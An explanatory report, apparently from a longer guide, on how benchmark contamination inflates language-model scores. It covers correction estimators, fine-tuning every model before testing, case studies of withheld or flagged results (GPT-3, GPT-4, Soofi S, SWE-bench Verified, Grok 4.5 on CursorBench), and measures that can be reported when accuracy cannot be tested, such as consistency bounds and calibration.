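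| Estimator | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy items | Medium items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

When the exposed items had many copies and exposure was unrelated to difficulty, the combined estimator cut the error from 13.1 points to 1.8, which makes the corrected score usable. When the exposed items were hard, the best estimator was still off by 10.5 points. When they were easy, correcting the score made it less accurate, because the model would have solved those items anyway and there was almost no inflation to remove.

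The problem is mainly *q*. On MMLU, the average of *q* was off by less than 1 point overall but by about 15 points on the hard items and 16 on the easy ones, presumably because *q* understated how much the items differ in difficulty. Results on other benchmarks varied. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, imputation cut the error on hard items from 25 points to 1.3.

The PopQA results also show that recognising exposed items isn't enough to correct a score. With 64 or more copies, Min-K%++ ranked exposed items above clean ones almost every time, but weighting only reduced the error from 24 points to 18.2. The estimators need probabilities, and these must have been poor even though the ranking was right.

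Items seen only once are very hard to recognise. On MMLU, the best measure ranked an item seen once above an unseen one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For items seen 16 times, it did so 79% of the time. Missing the items seen once matters less, because a single copy barely raised the score, and leaving it uncorrected caused an error of only 1.8 points.

### What spiking costs

About ten spiked items were enough to calibrate the memorisation predictor, because Platt scaling fits only two parameters. A fresh test of ten items would give an accuracy with a standard error of about 15 points. The correctness predictor needed several hundred clean items before imputation matched weighting.

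A developer might not have to spike every benchmark. When the researchers calibrated a simpler memorisation measure on inserted Wikipedia passages, weighting cut the error on heavily exposed MMLU items from 13.1 points to 5.5, and calibrating it on MMLU itself cut the error to 4.7. But on lightly exposed items, the Wikipedia version raised the error from 1.8 points to 3.6 on MMLU and from 0.9 to 5.7 on HellaSwag.

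Without spiking, evaluators have to guess where the line between seen and unseen items falls. Wei and colleagues adapted a rule from Singh and colleagues that picks the line giving the clearest gain in accuracy. The adapted rule usually marked about 60% of the items as seen, twice the true share.

These experiments were easier than real cases in some ways. All the contaminated items were exact copies, so the experiments don't show whether the method would recognise variants a developer generates from seeds. The researchers also removed the random differences between two training runs by using the standard model's results for the clean items. They treat any gain on unseen items as real learning, so this correction would leave a gain like the one on MuSR in the score.

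Spiking also needs the developer's cooperation and can't be done after training. If the developer releases the list of inserted items, outside auditors could run the correction themselves.

### Training every model first

A developer who wants to know which of two models is better can train both on the same relevant data before testing them, and may then not need to remove the effects of earlier practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed giving every model this training to correct for the uneven preparation they had found between older and newer models.

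Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the training split for five passes at three learning rates, chose the best version using separate validation items, and scored it on the test split.

If the ranking on one benchmark reflects general quality, other benchmarks should rank models similarly. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

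Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the extra training preserves real differences between models rather than simply making them more alike. They ranked models without instruction training by how well each predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning, and this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (τ = 0.78). So the later rankings reflect something the models already had. The training may still hide differences in specialised skills, which would matter to someone who plans to use a model as it is.

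In the first section's comparison, model A scored 78% after training on the 2,500 archive problems outside the test, and model B scored 70% without that training. Suppose both now train on those problems, and A then scores 79% and B scores 82%. A's earlier lead came from its extra training, and B is the better choice for someone who will train it for this kind of work. B's score as its developer released it is still 70%. Zhang and colleagues call what they measure *potential* and say it doesn't replace ordinary scores.

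The method doesn't correct for leaked test items either. If A had memorised answers to the 500 test problems, training both models on the other 2,500 would probably leave A with most of that advantage.

It also needs suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and left out six where fine-tuning went wrong, for example because over a fifth of the models failed to improve. Their results therefore come from benchmarks where the method was likely to work. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

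Their alternative uses the test questions themselves. A model first practises on a single question with a known answer. It then answers each of the other test questions many times, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often, without revealing the correct one. The choice of the first question changed the result by less than 1 point on MATH-500. Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points above the original model. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although the versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept a lead.

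Practising on the test questions could itself contaminate the score. Wang and Heckel checked for this by training models on half of MATH-500. The models did almost equally well on the other half, so they are unlikely to have memorised answers during the practice. But if a model had already memorised the answers in earlier training, it would tend to give them most often, and the method would reward it for doing so.

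Equal preparation may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models developers as competitors who choose how much to train for a benchmark. It proves that under current practice no outcome is stable, because some developer could always gain by changing its choice. If the evaluator tunes every model before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

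### When no remedy works

Without access to the training data, an evaluator doesn't know which items were exposed, so she can't drop them. Only the developer can spike the training data, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. She can still compare the model's results on two tests with those of other models. This may show that a score is suspiciously high, but she probably can't search the other models' training data either, so she has no clean baseline for calculating a corrected accuracy.

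Even with full access, a correction requires some unexposed items, and MBPP has none left for Olmo 3. Dropping the exposed items would leave nothing to score. Weighting also fails, because its formula divides zero by zero when *p* is 1 for every item. Imputation and the combined estimator would have to rely entirely on *q*, with no clean MBPP results to calibrate it.

A score is hardest to correct when the developer used the whole source as seeds, for example by generating training data from all 3,000 problems in the archive. The model would then have practised variants of all 500 test items but may never have seen their original wording, so a memorisation predictor could rate them all as clean. New problems from the same publisher wouldn't reveal the inflation, because the practice would help with them too. Training the other models on the same generated data would make a comparison fairer,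 but it wouldn't show how accurate any of them would have been without that data.

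## When should an accuracy figure be withheld?

A developer should withhold an accuracy figure when the model has seen so much of the test that no usable clean subset is left, and when a warning beside the figure wouldn't stop readers from misreading it. Developers have handled such results in very different ways, sometimes within a single document.

### Leaving the benchmark out

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers had to decide whether to withhold any of GPT-3's accuracy figures. They had tried to remove test items from the training data, but a bug in their filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. So they measured the remaining overlap and decided how to handle each benchmark based on how serious its overlap was.

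Four language-modelling tests based on Wikipedia, which measure how well a model predicts text, were almost entirely in the training data. So was the Children's Book Test, in which a model fills in a missing word in a story. The researchers had planned to report results on all five, but left them out because they couldn't extract a reliable clean subset. They instead reported a language-modelling result on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text older than the modern internet.

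"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" kept its scores on three reading-comprehension tests even though its search flagged more than 90% of the items, because every match inspected by hand contained only the passage, without the questions and answers. The translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues support that choice, since leaking only half of each test item had little effect.

OpenAI gave much less detail about GPT-4. It left BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, out of its results after finding that portions of the benchmark had accidentally entered the training data. The only explanation is a footnote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which doesn't identify the portions or give their size, so nobody outside the company can tell whether enough clean tasks remained to score.

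A German research consortium was far more open about Soofi S, a German and English model it released in July 2026. The revised version of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training dataset that the consortium meant to fill with reworded questions from the training splits of 25 benchmarks. The dataset also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark, in English and machine-translated German. GPQA has no training split, but its test questions carry the default label "train" on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, and the consortium's software selected data by label. People outside the project found the test questions by examining the published dataset.

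The consortium removed GPQA from every table, recalculated all the models' averages without it, and withdrew a group of held-out tests that had included it. The ranking didn't change, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). But Soofi S's English average rose from 70.1 at launch to 77.3, and its German average from 79.1 to 85.3, probably because the removed tests were harder than the rest. The revised comparison is fair because the other models' averages also leave those tests out, but someone who compared the new average with an old one would see a false improvement.

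In a separate section, the consortium still reported that accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, had risen from 32.3% to 43.4% during a late phase of training. Accuracy did not jump suddenly when the contaminated data came in, and scores on other tests rose by similar amounts (9 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, 18.3 on HumanEval). Without a comparison model trained on clean data, nobody can tell how much of the 11.1-point rise came from contamination.

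To prevent a repeat, the consortium now checks each dataset's splits against its original publication, which would have caught the GPQA error. It also searches the final training data for runs of words shared with the tests. That search would probably have missed these questions, because similar filters caught very few reworded items when Spiesberger and colleagues tried them. The intended part of the dataset can still skew comparisons. If any of the 25 benchmarks are among the reported tests, Soofi S was trained on questions from the same source, and other models may not have been.

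### Publishing with a warning

OpenAI published two of GPT-3's doubtful results with asterisks. On PIQA, the search flagged 29% of the items, and accuracy was 3 points lower on the clean subset. The researchers found a similar drop in a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, so they suspected that the flagged items were simply easier. They couldn't prove this, so they kept the asterisk. For the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the training data contained 132 of the items in a different format, but the score on the clean subset was only 2.6% lower.

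GPT-4's score of 92% on GSM8K also needs qualification, because OpenAI deliberately trained the model on part of the benchmark's training split. OpenAI advised readers to treat the result as between few-shot performance and full training on the benchmark. The warning is clear, but the score still appears in a table beside 57.1% for GPT-3.5 and 58.8% for the best few-shot result from another developer's model. A reader who looks only at the table may attribute GPT-4's whole lead to general ability, when part of it reflects training on the benchmark.

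OpenAI's rule for exams was to publish the lower of GPT-4's scores on the full exam and on only the questions the company hadn't found in the training data. The table gives some of the scores for the version of GPT-4 that could read images.

| Exam | Share found in training data | Full exam | Clean questions | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 39% | 163 | 169 | 163 |
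| SAT Math | 7% | 710 | 700 | 700 |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 | 165 | 163 |
| AP English Literature | 92% | 2 | None | 2 |
| GRE Writing | 100% | 4 | None | 4 |

Reporting the lower score is a good way to avoid overstating a model's accuracy, but it doesn't correct for contamination. GPT-4 scored higher on the uncontaminated LSAT questions than on the full exam, perhaps because the contaminated questions were harder.

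The rule of reporting the lowest score fails when there is no clean score, because only one score is available. OpenAI found both of the GRE Writing test's essay prompts in the training data, but published the result anyway and disclosed the overlap in an appendix. The harm was probably small, since OpenAI searched for the prompts and not for finished essays. But someone who read only the description of the rule would wrongly assume that OpenAI had a clean score for comparison.

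### Abandoning SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults, and recommended that other developers stop too. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

First, models had memorized some of the tasks. OpenAI noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that it had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software's developers might have added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

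OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct fix and could have revealed it, so OpenAI had a second model judge whether it had done so in the strongest cases. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and its exact fix when given only the task's identifier.

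These examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but they don't show how much this raised the scores. OpenAI published selected examples without saying how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so *f* in the inflation formula is unknown. OpenAI also reported evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but didn't say how much better.

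The second reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct fixes for not using a function name that the description never mentioned. Others tested features that nobody had asked for.

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark. If a model can't solve them without inside knowledge, its highest possible score without that knowledge is about 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The two problems also reinforce each other. When a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage over one that has to guess. At scores this close to the limit, an extra point may reflect better recall without any improvement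 in programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because, when it questioned models, it found less recall of that benchmark and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that recommendation in July 2026 because of broken tasks, not contamination. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while OpenAI's reviewing engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall.

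Some of SWE-Bench Pro's tests were too strict and others let incomplete fixes pass, so the faults could lower or raise a score. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Only 531 tasks were free of problems by the smaller of the two counts, so at least 56 of those passes must have been on broken tasks.

Broken tasks are easier to handle than leaked ones because anyone with a list of the broken tasks can drop them and rescore every model on the rest. A list of leaked tasks is usually unavailable and may differ for every model. Still, the episode shows that a benchmark needs its own audit before it replaces a contaminated one.

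### One score, left out and ranked

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, handled the same contaminated result in two ways. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, a model it trained with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's benchmark of tasks from real sessions with its editor, presumably because some of the tasks involve that code.

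Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, left out the CursorBench score. Cursor explained why in a footnote and said the exact effect was unclear. But in the same month, a chart caption on Cursor's product page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, listed CursorBench among the results shown. Cursor also ranked Grok 4.5's high-effort setting seventh on its CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard, at 66.7%, with an asterisk and a note below the table.

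A small change in the score would have moved that rank a long way. Grok 4.5's true rank was tenth if the exposure added 2 points to its scores, and fourteenth if it added 4. The result also made the model look like good value, since it cost $1.51 a task and Claude Opus 5 at high effort cost $3.91 for the same score. A customer might well choose Grok 4.5 on that basis, but could not tell from the note whether the choice was sound.

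The leaderboard for the next major version, CursorBench 4.0, omits Grok 4.5 but includes the later Grok 4.6 and 4.7. Cursor had said that it removed the code from the training data for future models. The launch post was a better way to handle the problem than the first leaderboard, because it disclosed the exposure without giving the model a rank that the company couldn't support.

### Why a warning may not be enough

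People repeat numbers without their qualifications. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks chosen for their difficulty. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that figure as the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks the audit found make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and nobody had audited the other 362 tasks.

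A contamination warning, such as an asterisk attached to a model's name, can also easily get lost when one website copies data from another. Epoch AI, a research group, takes its CursorBench scores from Cursor's leaderboard. Its description of the data it keeps lists the effort setting, cost, token use and number of steps, but not contamination warnings.

Even a reader who sees the warning may not be able to use it. If a developer writes that a score of 66.7% is too high by an unknown amount, the reader doesn't know how much to subtract, and ignoring either the score or the warning won't give her a better estimate.

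Averages cause more trouble because they hide the affected result. If a leak raises one of ten benchmark scores by 12 points, the average rises by 1.2 points, which is more than FlexiSLM's overall lead over Qwen2.5-Omni in its faster setting before Li and colleagues removed the exposed questions. Readers who look only at the average will miss a warning placed beside the individual score.

Withholding a score doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter, correctly quoted Cursor's footnote but claimed that the training set had "memorized the answers", although Cursor had disclosed only that its code was in the training data. Still, the launch post contained no inflated score for the newsletter to repeat.

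### What readers lose when a score disappears

The first argument for publishing is that it gives other developers useful evidence. If the Soofi consortium had deleted every mention of GPQA, they wouldn't know that a leak can produce a gradual rise in scores that looks just like ordinary progress. Some might have kept relying on sudden jumps to detect leaks.

A published result can also be corrected later if the developer releases the model's answer to each item. For example, if someone discovers which 150 of a benchmark's 500 items were in the model's training data, anyone can use the released answers to rescore the other 350. If the developer withheld everything, a later researcher would have to run the model again, and the developer might have retired it by then. The Decoder reported that the Soofi consortium had released about 152,000 individual results for checking.

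The most worrying objection is that developers could use contamination as an excuse to hide poor results. Almost every old public benchmark partly overlaps with a web crawl, so the excuse is usually available. Suppose a model's true accuracy is the same on ten benchmarks, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. If the developer drops the three lowest scores and blames contamination, the average of the other seven will be about 1.4 points too high, even if everything the developer says about overlap is true.

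The Decoder similarly suggested that OpenAI might benefit from retiring SWE-bench Verified because contamination made rivals look better on it. It offered no evidence that this was OpenAI's motive, and OpenAI had begun by describing contamination in its own model. But an outsider can't rule out such a motive when a company decides which benchmarks to drop after seeing everyone's scores.

Disclosure can also draw more criticism than silence. *Model Drop* praised Cursor for admitting the problem, then cited it as one reason to distrust all the other charts for Grok 4.5. Cursor might have avoided that criticism by quietly leaving out the benchmark.

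The first two arguments support publishing the evidence, but developers can do that without including a contaminated score in a results table or an average. The Soofi consortium kept the history of its GPQA scores but removed them from every comparison, which gave readers most of what either side wants. To prevent selective omission, developers need to choose the rule for withholding scores before they see them. For example, a developer could commit to leaving out any benchmark with more than half of its items exposed, whether or not the result is flattering. OpenAI's lower-of-two rule for exams also limits the freedom to choose which scores to report, as long as a clean score exists.

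### Choosing among four outcomes

The evaluator should first check whether a rerun would solve the problem. If the prompt contained leaked material or the settings were faulty, she can correct the error and test again. The Soofi consortium's first settings cut off long solutions before the final answer, and its model scored 9.8% on a set of mathematics problems. After the consortium corrected the settings and retested every model, its model scored 79.4%.

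Exposure in training is permanent for that model, so the evaluator has to decide what to do with the score. She can work through four options in order:

1. If the exposure could have added only a negligible amount, report the score normally.
2. If enough clean items remain, report the full and clean scores together.
3. If they don't, but the score still supports some limited claim, report it with a warning and keep it out of any ranking or average.
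4. If it supports no useful claim, withhold it and give the reason.

The inflation formula helps with the first option. Exposure to a share *f* of the items can add at most *f* × 100 points through those items, even if the model would otherwise have failed all of them. OpenAI found about 0.6% of MMLU in GPT-4's training data, which limits the direct inflation to about 0.6 points. The total inflation could be larger if the search missed many exposed items or the gain spread to unexposed ones.

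The second option requires a clean subset large enough to give a useful estimate. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2.5 points with 380 clean items and 6.9 points with 50. GPT-4's English literature exam had only ten clean multiple-choice questions. The model got 60% of those right and 72.7% of all 55, but the standard error on the ten is about 15 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even with a large clean subset, the evaluator should report both scores, because the exposed and clean items may differ in difficulty. If the developer generated training data from the benchmark, accuracy on the whole clean subset may be inflated, and the evaluator should use the third option.

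A contaminated score can still support a limited claim. Contamination usually raises accuracy, so a low score, such as the 6% to 8% that Shen and colleagues' models scored on Humanity's Last Exam, is a rough upper limit on accuracy without contamination. A high score is less informative, but it may be accurate for a narrower claim. Model A's 78%, for example, was accurate for new problems from the arithmetic archive. Cursor could also have reported Grok 4.5's CursorBench score as a limited claim by listing it below the leaderboard without a rank.

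Withholding an accuracy figure is the right choice when a model scores highly on a test it has almost entirely seen. The score is then only an upper limit on the model's true accuracy. A limit of 95% is too high to be useful, and there are too few clean items for a better estimate. This happened with GPT-3's Wikipedia tests. The same would apply to a developer who generated training problems from the whole arithmetic archive and then wanted to claim that her model was good at arithmetic in general. She can still report other measures instead, but she should name the missing benchmark and explain what happened.

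When one model's score is withheld, the other models' scores are still valid if those models had no exposure to the benchmark. The table can report them and leave the affected model's cell blank, but the averages should then use only benchmarks on which every model has a score. The Soofi consortium instead removed GPQA for every model, which kept the averages comparable but also discarded results that may have been valid.

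Exposure to the test is hardest to judge for closed models. If an outside evaluator wrote the test items after the model's training ended and kept them private, she can report the score normally. If the model recites answers from the test, she should treat it as exposed. If the test is old and public but the model shows no sign of recall, exposure is unknown, and withholding the accuracy figure is the cautious choice.

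Applied strictly, that rule would remove many commercial models from rankings on old benchmarks. Someone who needs only a rough ordering might reasonably keep them in, since the order often stays the same when models have had similar exposure to the test data, but a two-point lead would be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

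## What can be reported when accuracy cannot be tested?

An evaluator who can't test a model's accuracy can still report what the model costs to run, how long it takes, how often software can read its output, and how its answers change when the question changes. None of these measures replaces accuracy, and most of them can change if the model has memorized the test. Calibration, which people often report alongside accuracy, requires the same answer key, so it can't be tested either.

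| Measure | Needs the answer key? | How memorisation could shift it | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No, except for cost per correct answer | Lower, if recall shortens the output | What these items cost to run at stated prices |
| Latency | No | Lower, if recall shortens the output | How long the model took on this hardware |
| Output length | No | Shorter, if the model skips the working | How much the model writes on these items |
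| Valid format | No | Higher, if the model learned the benchmark's format with its answers | How often software can read the output |
| Refusal rate | No, but judging a refusal takes a label | Either way | How often the model declines these requests |
| Consistency | No | Higher if recall survives rewording, lower if it doesn't | An upper limit on accuracy |
| Agreement between models | Only for comparing errors | Higher, if the models learned the same answers | An upper limit on the models' average accuracy |
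| Calibration | Yes | Either way | None, on exposed items |
| Difference between conditions | Only for comparing accuracy | Usually smaller, but larger if one condition makes recall easier | The effect of the change on this model and these items |

### Cost, speed and length

Cost is the safest figure to report, because it is the number of tokens multiplied by the price. But most readers want to know what their own questions will cost, and a model may write less when it has memorized the answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) provides indirect evidence, finding that the accuracy gap between contaminated and clean questions widened as more of the reasoning before the final answer was cut. So models can do without the reasoning on questions they have memorized, though this doesn't show that they write less when none of it is cut. An evaluator can check by running a few dozen new questions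 of the same kind and comparing the lengths of the responses.

Cost per correct answer is less safe to report because it depends on accuracy. If a model costs $2 per task and scores 80%, each correct answer seems to cost $2.50. If its true accuracy is 60%, each correct answer actually costs $3.33.

Latency depends on the computer as well as the model. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, timed a small model that makes decisions about invoices, security alerts and other business records. The median time for a case with five decisions was 96 milliseconds. A repeat measurement gave 204 milliseconds because the computer was also training another model. A report should therefore state the hardware, settings and load with any latency figure.

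Some researchers also use response length to argue that a model isn't reciting. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) treats lengths as a sign of recall if their standard deviation is below 15% of the mean. All its datasets were above that threshold, and 89% to 100% of the responses were unique. I don't find this very reassuring, because a model can have memorized the answer 73 and still write a new explanation of any length. Two models that have both memorized the answer will also rarely explain it in the same words.

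### Format and refusals

Reporting the share of usable outputs separately keeps readers from mistaking a formatting failure for a lack of ability. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models that handle both text and images. One task was to classify the symmetry of a mathematical function. When the prompt also asked for a report on how the model had used its inputs, Gemma 4 E2B's score fell from 97.9 to 83.7. But it scored 93.6 on the 311 of its 384 outputs that were usable, so most of the apparent drop came from outputs that the software couldn't use.

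Training on copies of a benchmark also trains a model on the benchmark's answer format, so the model may follow an unfamiliar format less reliably. If the evaluator's software forces every output into a valid format, the share of valid outputs does not measure how well the model follows the format.

An evaluator can count refusals without an answer key, but has to judge each request to decide whether the model was right to refuse. Memorisation could raise or lower the count. A model might answer an exam question it recognises but decline a new one. If it trained on the prompts from a safety test, it might refuse those prompts but answer the same requests when they are reworded. The refusal rate on a leaked test therefore applies only to those prompts, and the evaluator should test reworded versions before claiming more.

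### What consistency can prove

Different answers to the same question can show that a model is wrong even if nobody knows the right answer. The bakery problem and its reworded version about seedlings have the same answer, so if a model outputs 73 rolls and 83 seedlings, at least one answer is wrong.

This gives an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose an evaluator asks every item in two wordings, and the model's answers differ on a share *d* of the items. On those items at most one of the two answers is right, so accuracy there is at most one half. On the remaining 1 − *d*, both answers could be right. The average accuracy over the two wordings is therefore at most

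(1 − *d*) + *d*/2 = 1 − *d*/2

If *d* is 0.2, the model's average accuracy across the original and reworded items is at most 90%. The model could still get every original item right, but it would then get at most 80% of the reworded ones right.

With more than two wordings, accuracy on an item is at most the share of the most common answer. If a model gives one answer to three of five wordings and two other answers once each, it can be right at most 60% of the time. The evaluator averages these shares over all items to get an upper limit on overall accuracy.

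The limit is exact for the items she tested if both wordings have the same single correct answer and her software treats "0.5" and "1/2" as equal. If the rewording changed the correct answer on 5% of the items, both answers could be right on those items, and the limit rises from 90% to 92.5%. The limit for new items from the same source also has sampling error. With 250 items and *d* at 0.2, the 95% interval for *d* runs from 0.15 to 0.25, which puts the limit between 87.5% and 92.5%.

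Perfect consistency proves nothing about accuracy. A model that answers 73 to every problem never contradicts itself.

A similar check would catch the model that always answers 73. The evaluator changes a number so that the answer has to change, for example by having the bakery sell 96 rolls instead of 95. She doesn't need to know either answer, only that they can't be equal. If the model gives the same answer to both versions on a share *s* of the items, its average accuracy across the two versions is at most 1 − *s*/2. For this model, *s* is 1 and the limit is 50%.

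*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both kinds of edit to separate recall from reasoning. A model that relies on memory may keep its old answer when the meaning changes, and may fail when only the wording changes. Careless reading could cause the same mistakes, so they suggest memorisation but don't prove it. The limits on accuracy hold whatever the cause.

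Passing both checks doesn't prove ability either, because a model can pass them with every answer wrong. A model that always adds the rolls sold instead of subtracting them would output 263 for both the bakery and the seedlings, then 264 when the bakery sells one more roll.

### Consistency checks where nobody has the answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to tasks that people can't mark. One was chess, where the best programs are far stronger than any human. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. The researchers took 200,000 such positions and compared the evaluations that the program Leela Chess Zero gave to equivalent boards. Evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by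 more than 0.5 for 0.09%, or about 180. For each of those 180, at least one evaluation must be badly wrong, even if nobody knows the right one.

GPT-4 was also asked for forecasts. Its probabilities for an event and the opposite event should add up to 100%, but for 10.9% of the pairs the sum was off by more than 20 points. In a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been *worse*.

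A model can improve on one check while getting worse on another. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The researchers warn that a model that passes simple checks still doesn't deserve absolute trust.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether consistency goes along with accuracy. It compared ten kinds of consistency check with the Brier score, using events that happened after the models' training data ended, so the researchers knew the outcomes but the models did not. The best results came from a check on conditional probabilities, which tests whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, equals the probability that both happen. Inconsistency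 on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

So the choice of check matters a great deal. The conditional check correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the study compared a fairly small group of forecasting systems, and some of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. An evaluator could use such a check as a rough guide to accuracy after confirming that the two correlate on questions with known outcomes.

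Consistency stops being a useful guide to accuracy if someone optimises for it. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them agree with one another. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

A more recent example shows that consistent answers can still be poor. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities and asked them to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 chose the same phrases every time it was given the same numbers, for a perfect consistency score of 1. Its calibration score was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, because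 it kept choosing moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were.

That study uses "calibration" to mean that stronger phrases go with larger numbers, whereas the word usually means that confidence matches accuracy. The 0.37 also depends on the definition of uncertainty, and rises to 0.57 when the researchers use the spread of the probabilities instead. Even so, anyone who looked only at consistency would have found no fault with GPT-5.4.

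### Agreement between models

If two models answer the same items and disagree on a share *d* of them, at most one model can be right on each item where they disagree. Their average accuracy is therefore at most 1 − *d*/2, the same bound as for two wordings. For example, two models that disagree on 30% of the items have an average accuracy of at most 85%.

High agreement is much harder to interpret. The models may agree because both are right, because they share a misconception, or because both trained on the same leaked answers. If both give an incorrect answer that matches the benchmark's key, a shared leak becomes more likely, but only someone who can find errors in the key would notice.

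Researchers also measure whether two models fail on the same items. This is called *error consistency*, and it does need the answer key. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Their expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the two accuracies are equal, κ is the share of responses one model would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement.

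Contamination makes this measure less informative by pushing accuracy towards 100%. Two unrelated models with 60% accuracy agree on 52% of items by chance, which leaves 48 points for a closer relationship to show. At 95% accuracy they agree on 90.5% by chance, which leaves less than 10. If one model scores 100%, κ is zero whatever the other model does, and if both do, it is undefined. The estimates are also noisy, and Klein and colleagues found that intervals could be about 0.2 wide even with 400 items, on a scale whose maximum is 1.

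### Why calibration falls with accuracy

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. An evaluator can't check this without knowing which answers are right. On a leaked test, she can measure calibration, but the result describes the model's confidence on questions it has already seen.

A leak can make a model's calibration look worse or better than it is. Suppose a model says it is 70% confident but gets only 60% of new questions right, making it overconfident by 10 points. If a leak raises its accuracy to 95% and its stated confidence doesn't change, it will look underconfident by 25 points. But the leak may raise its confidence too. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) explains that contamination concentrates a model's probability on the correct answers. If the model is 95% confident and 95%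 accurate on the leaked test, it will look perfectly calibrated, but that result doesn't show how it will do on new questions.

Nandakishore fitted a confidence adjustment for a model once on clean items and once on 400 decisions that the model had trained on, then tested both versions on unseen items. Accuracy was identical, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.024 with the clean fit and 0.087 with the contaminated one. The model had done unusually well on the items it had trained on, so the contaminated fit made it too confident about new ones. This was close to a worst case, because every item used for that fit came from the training data.

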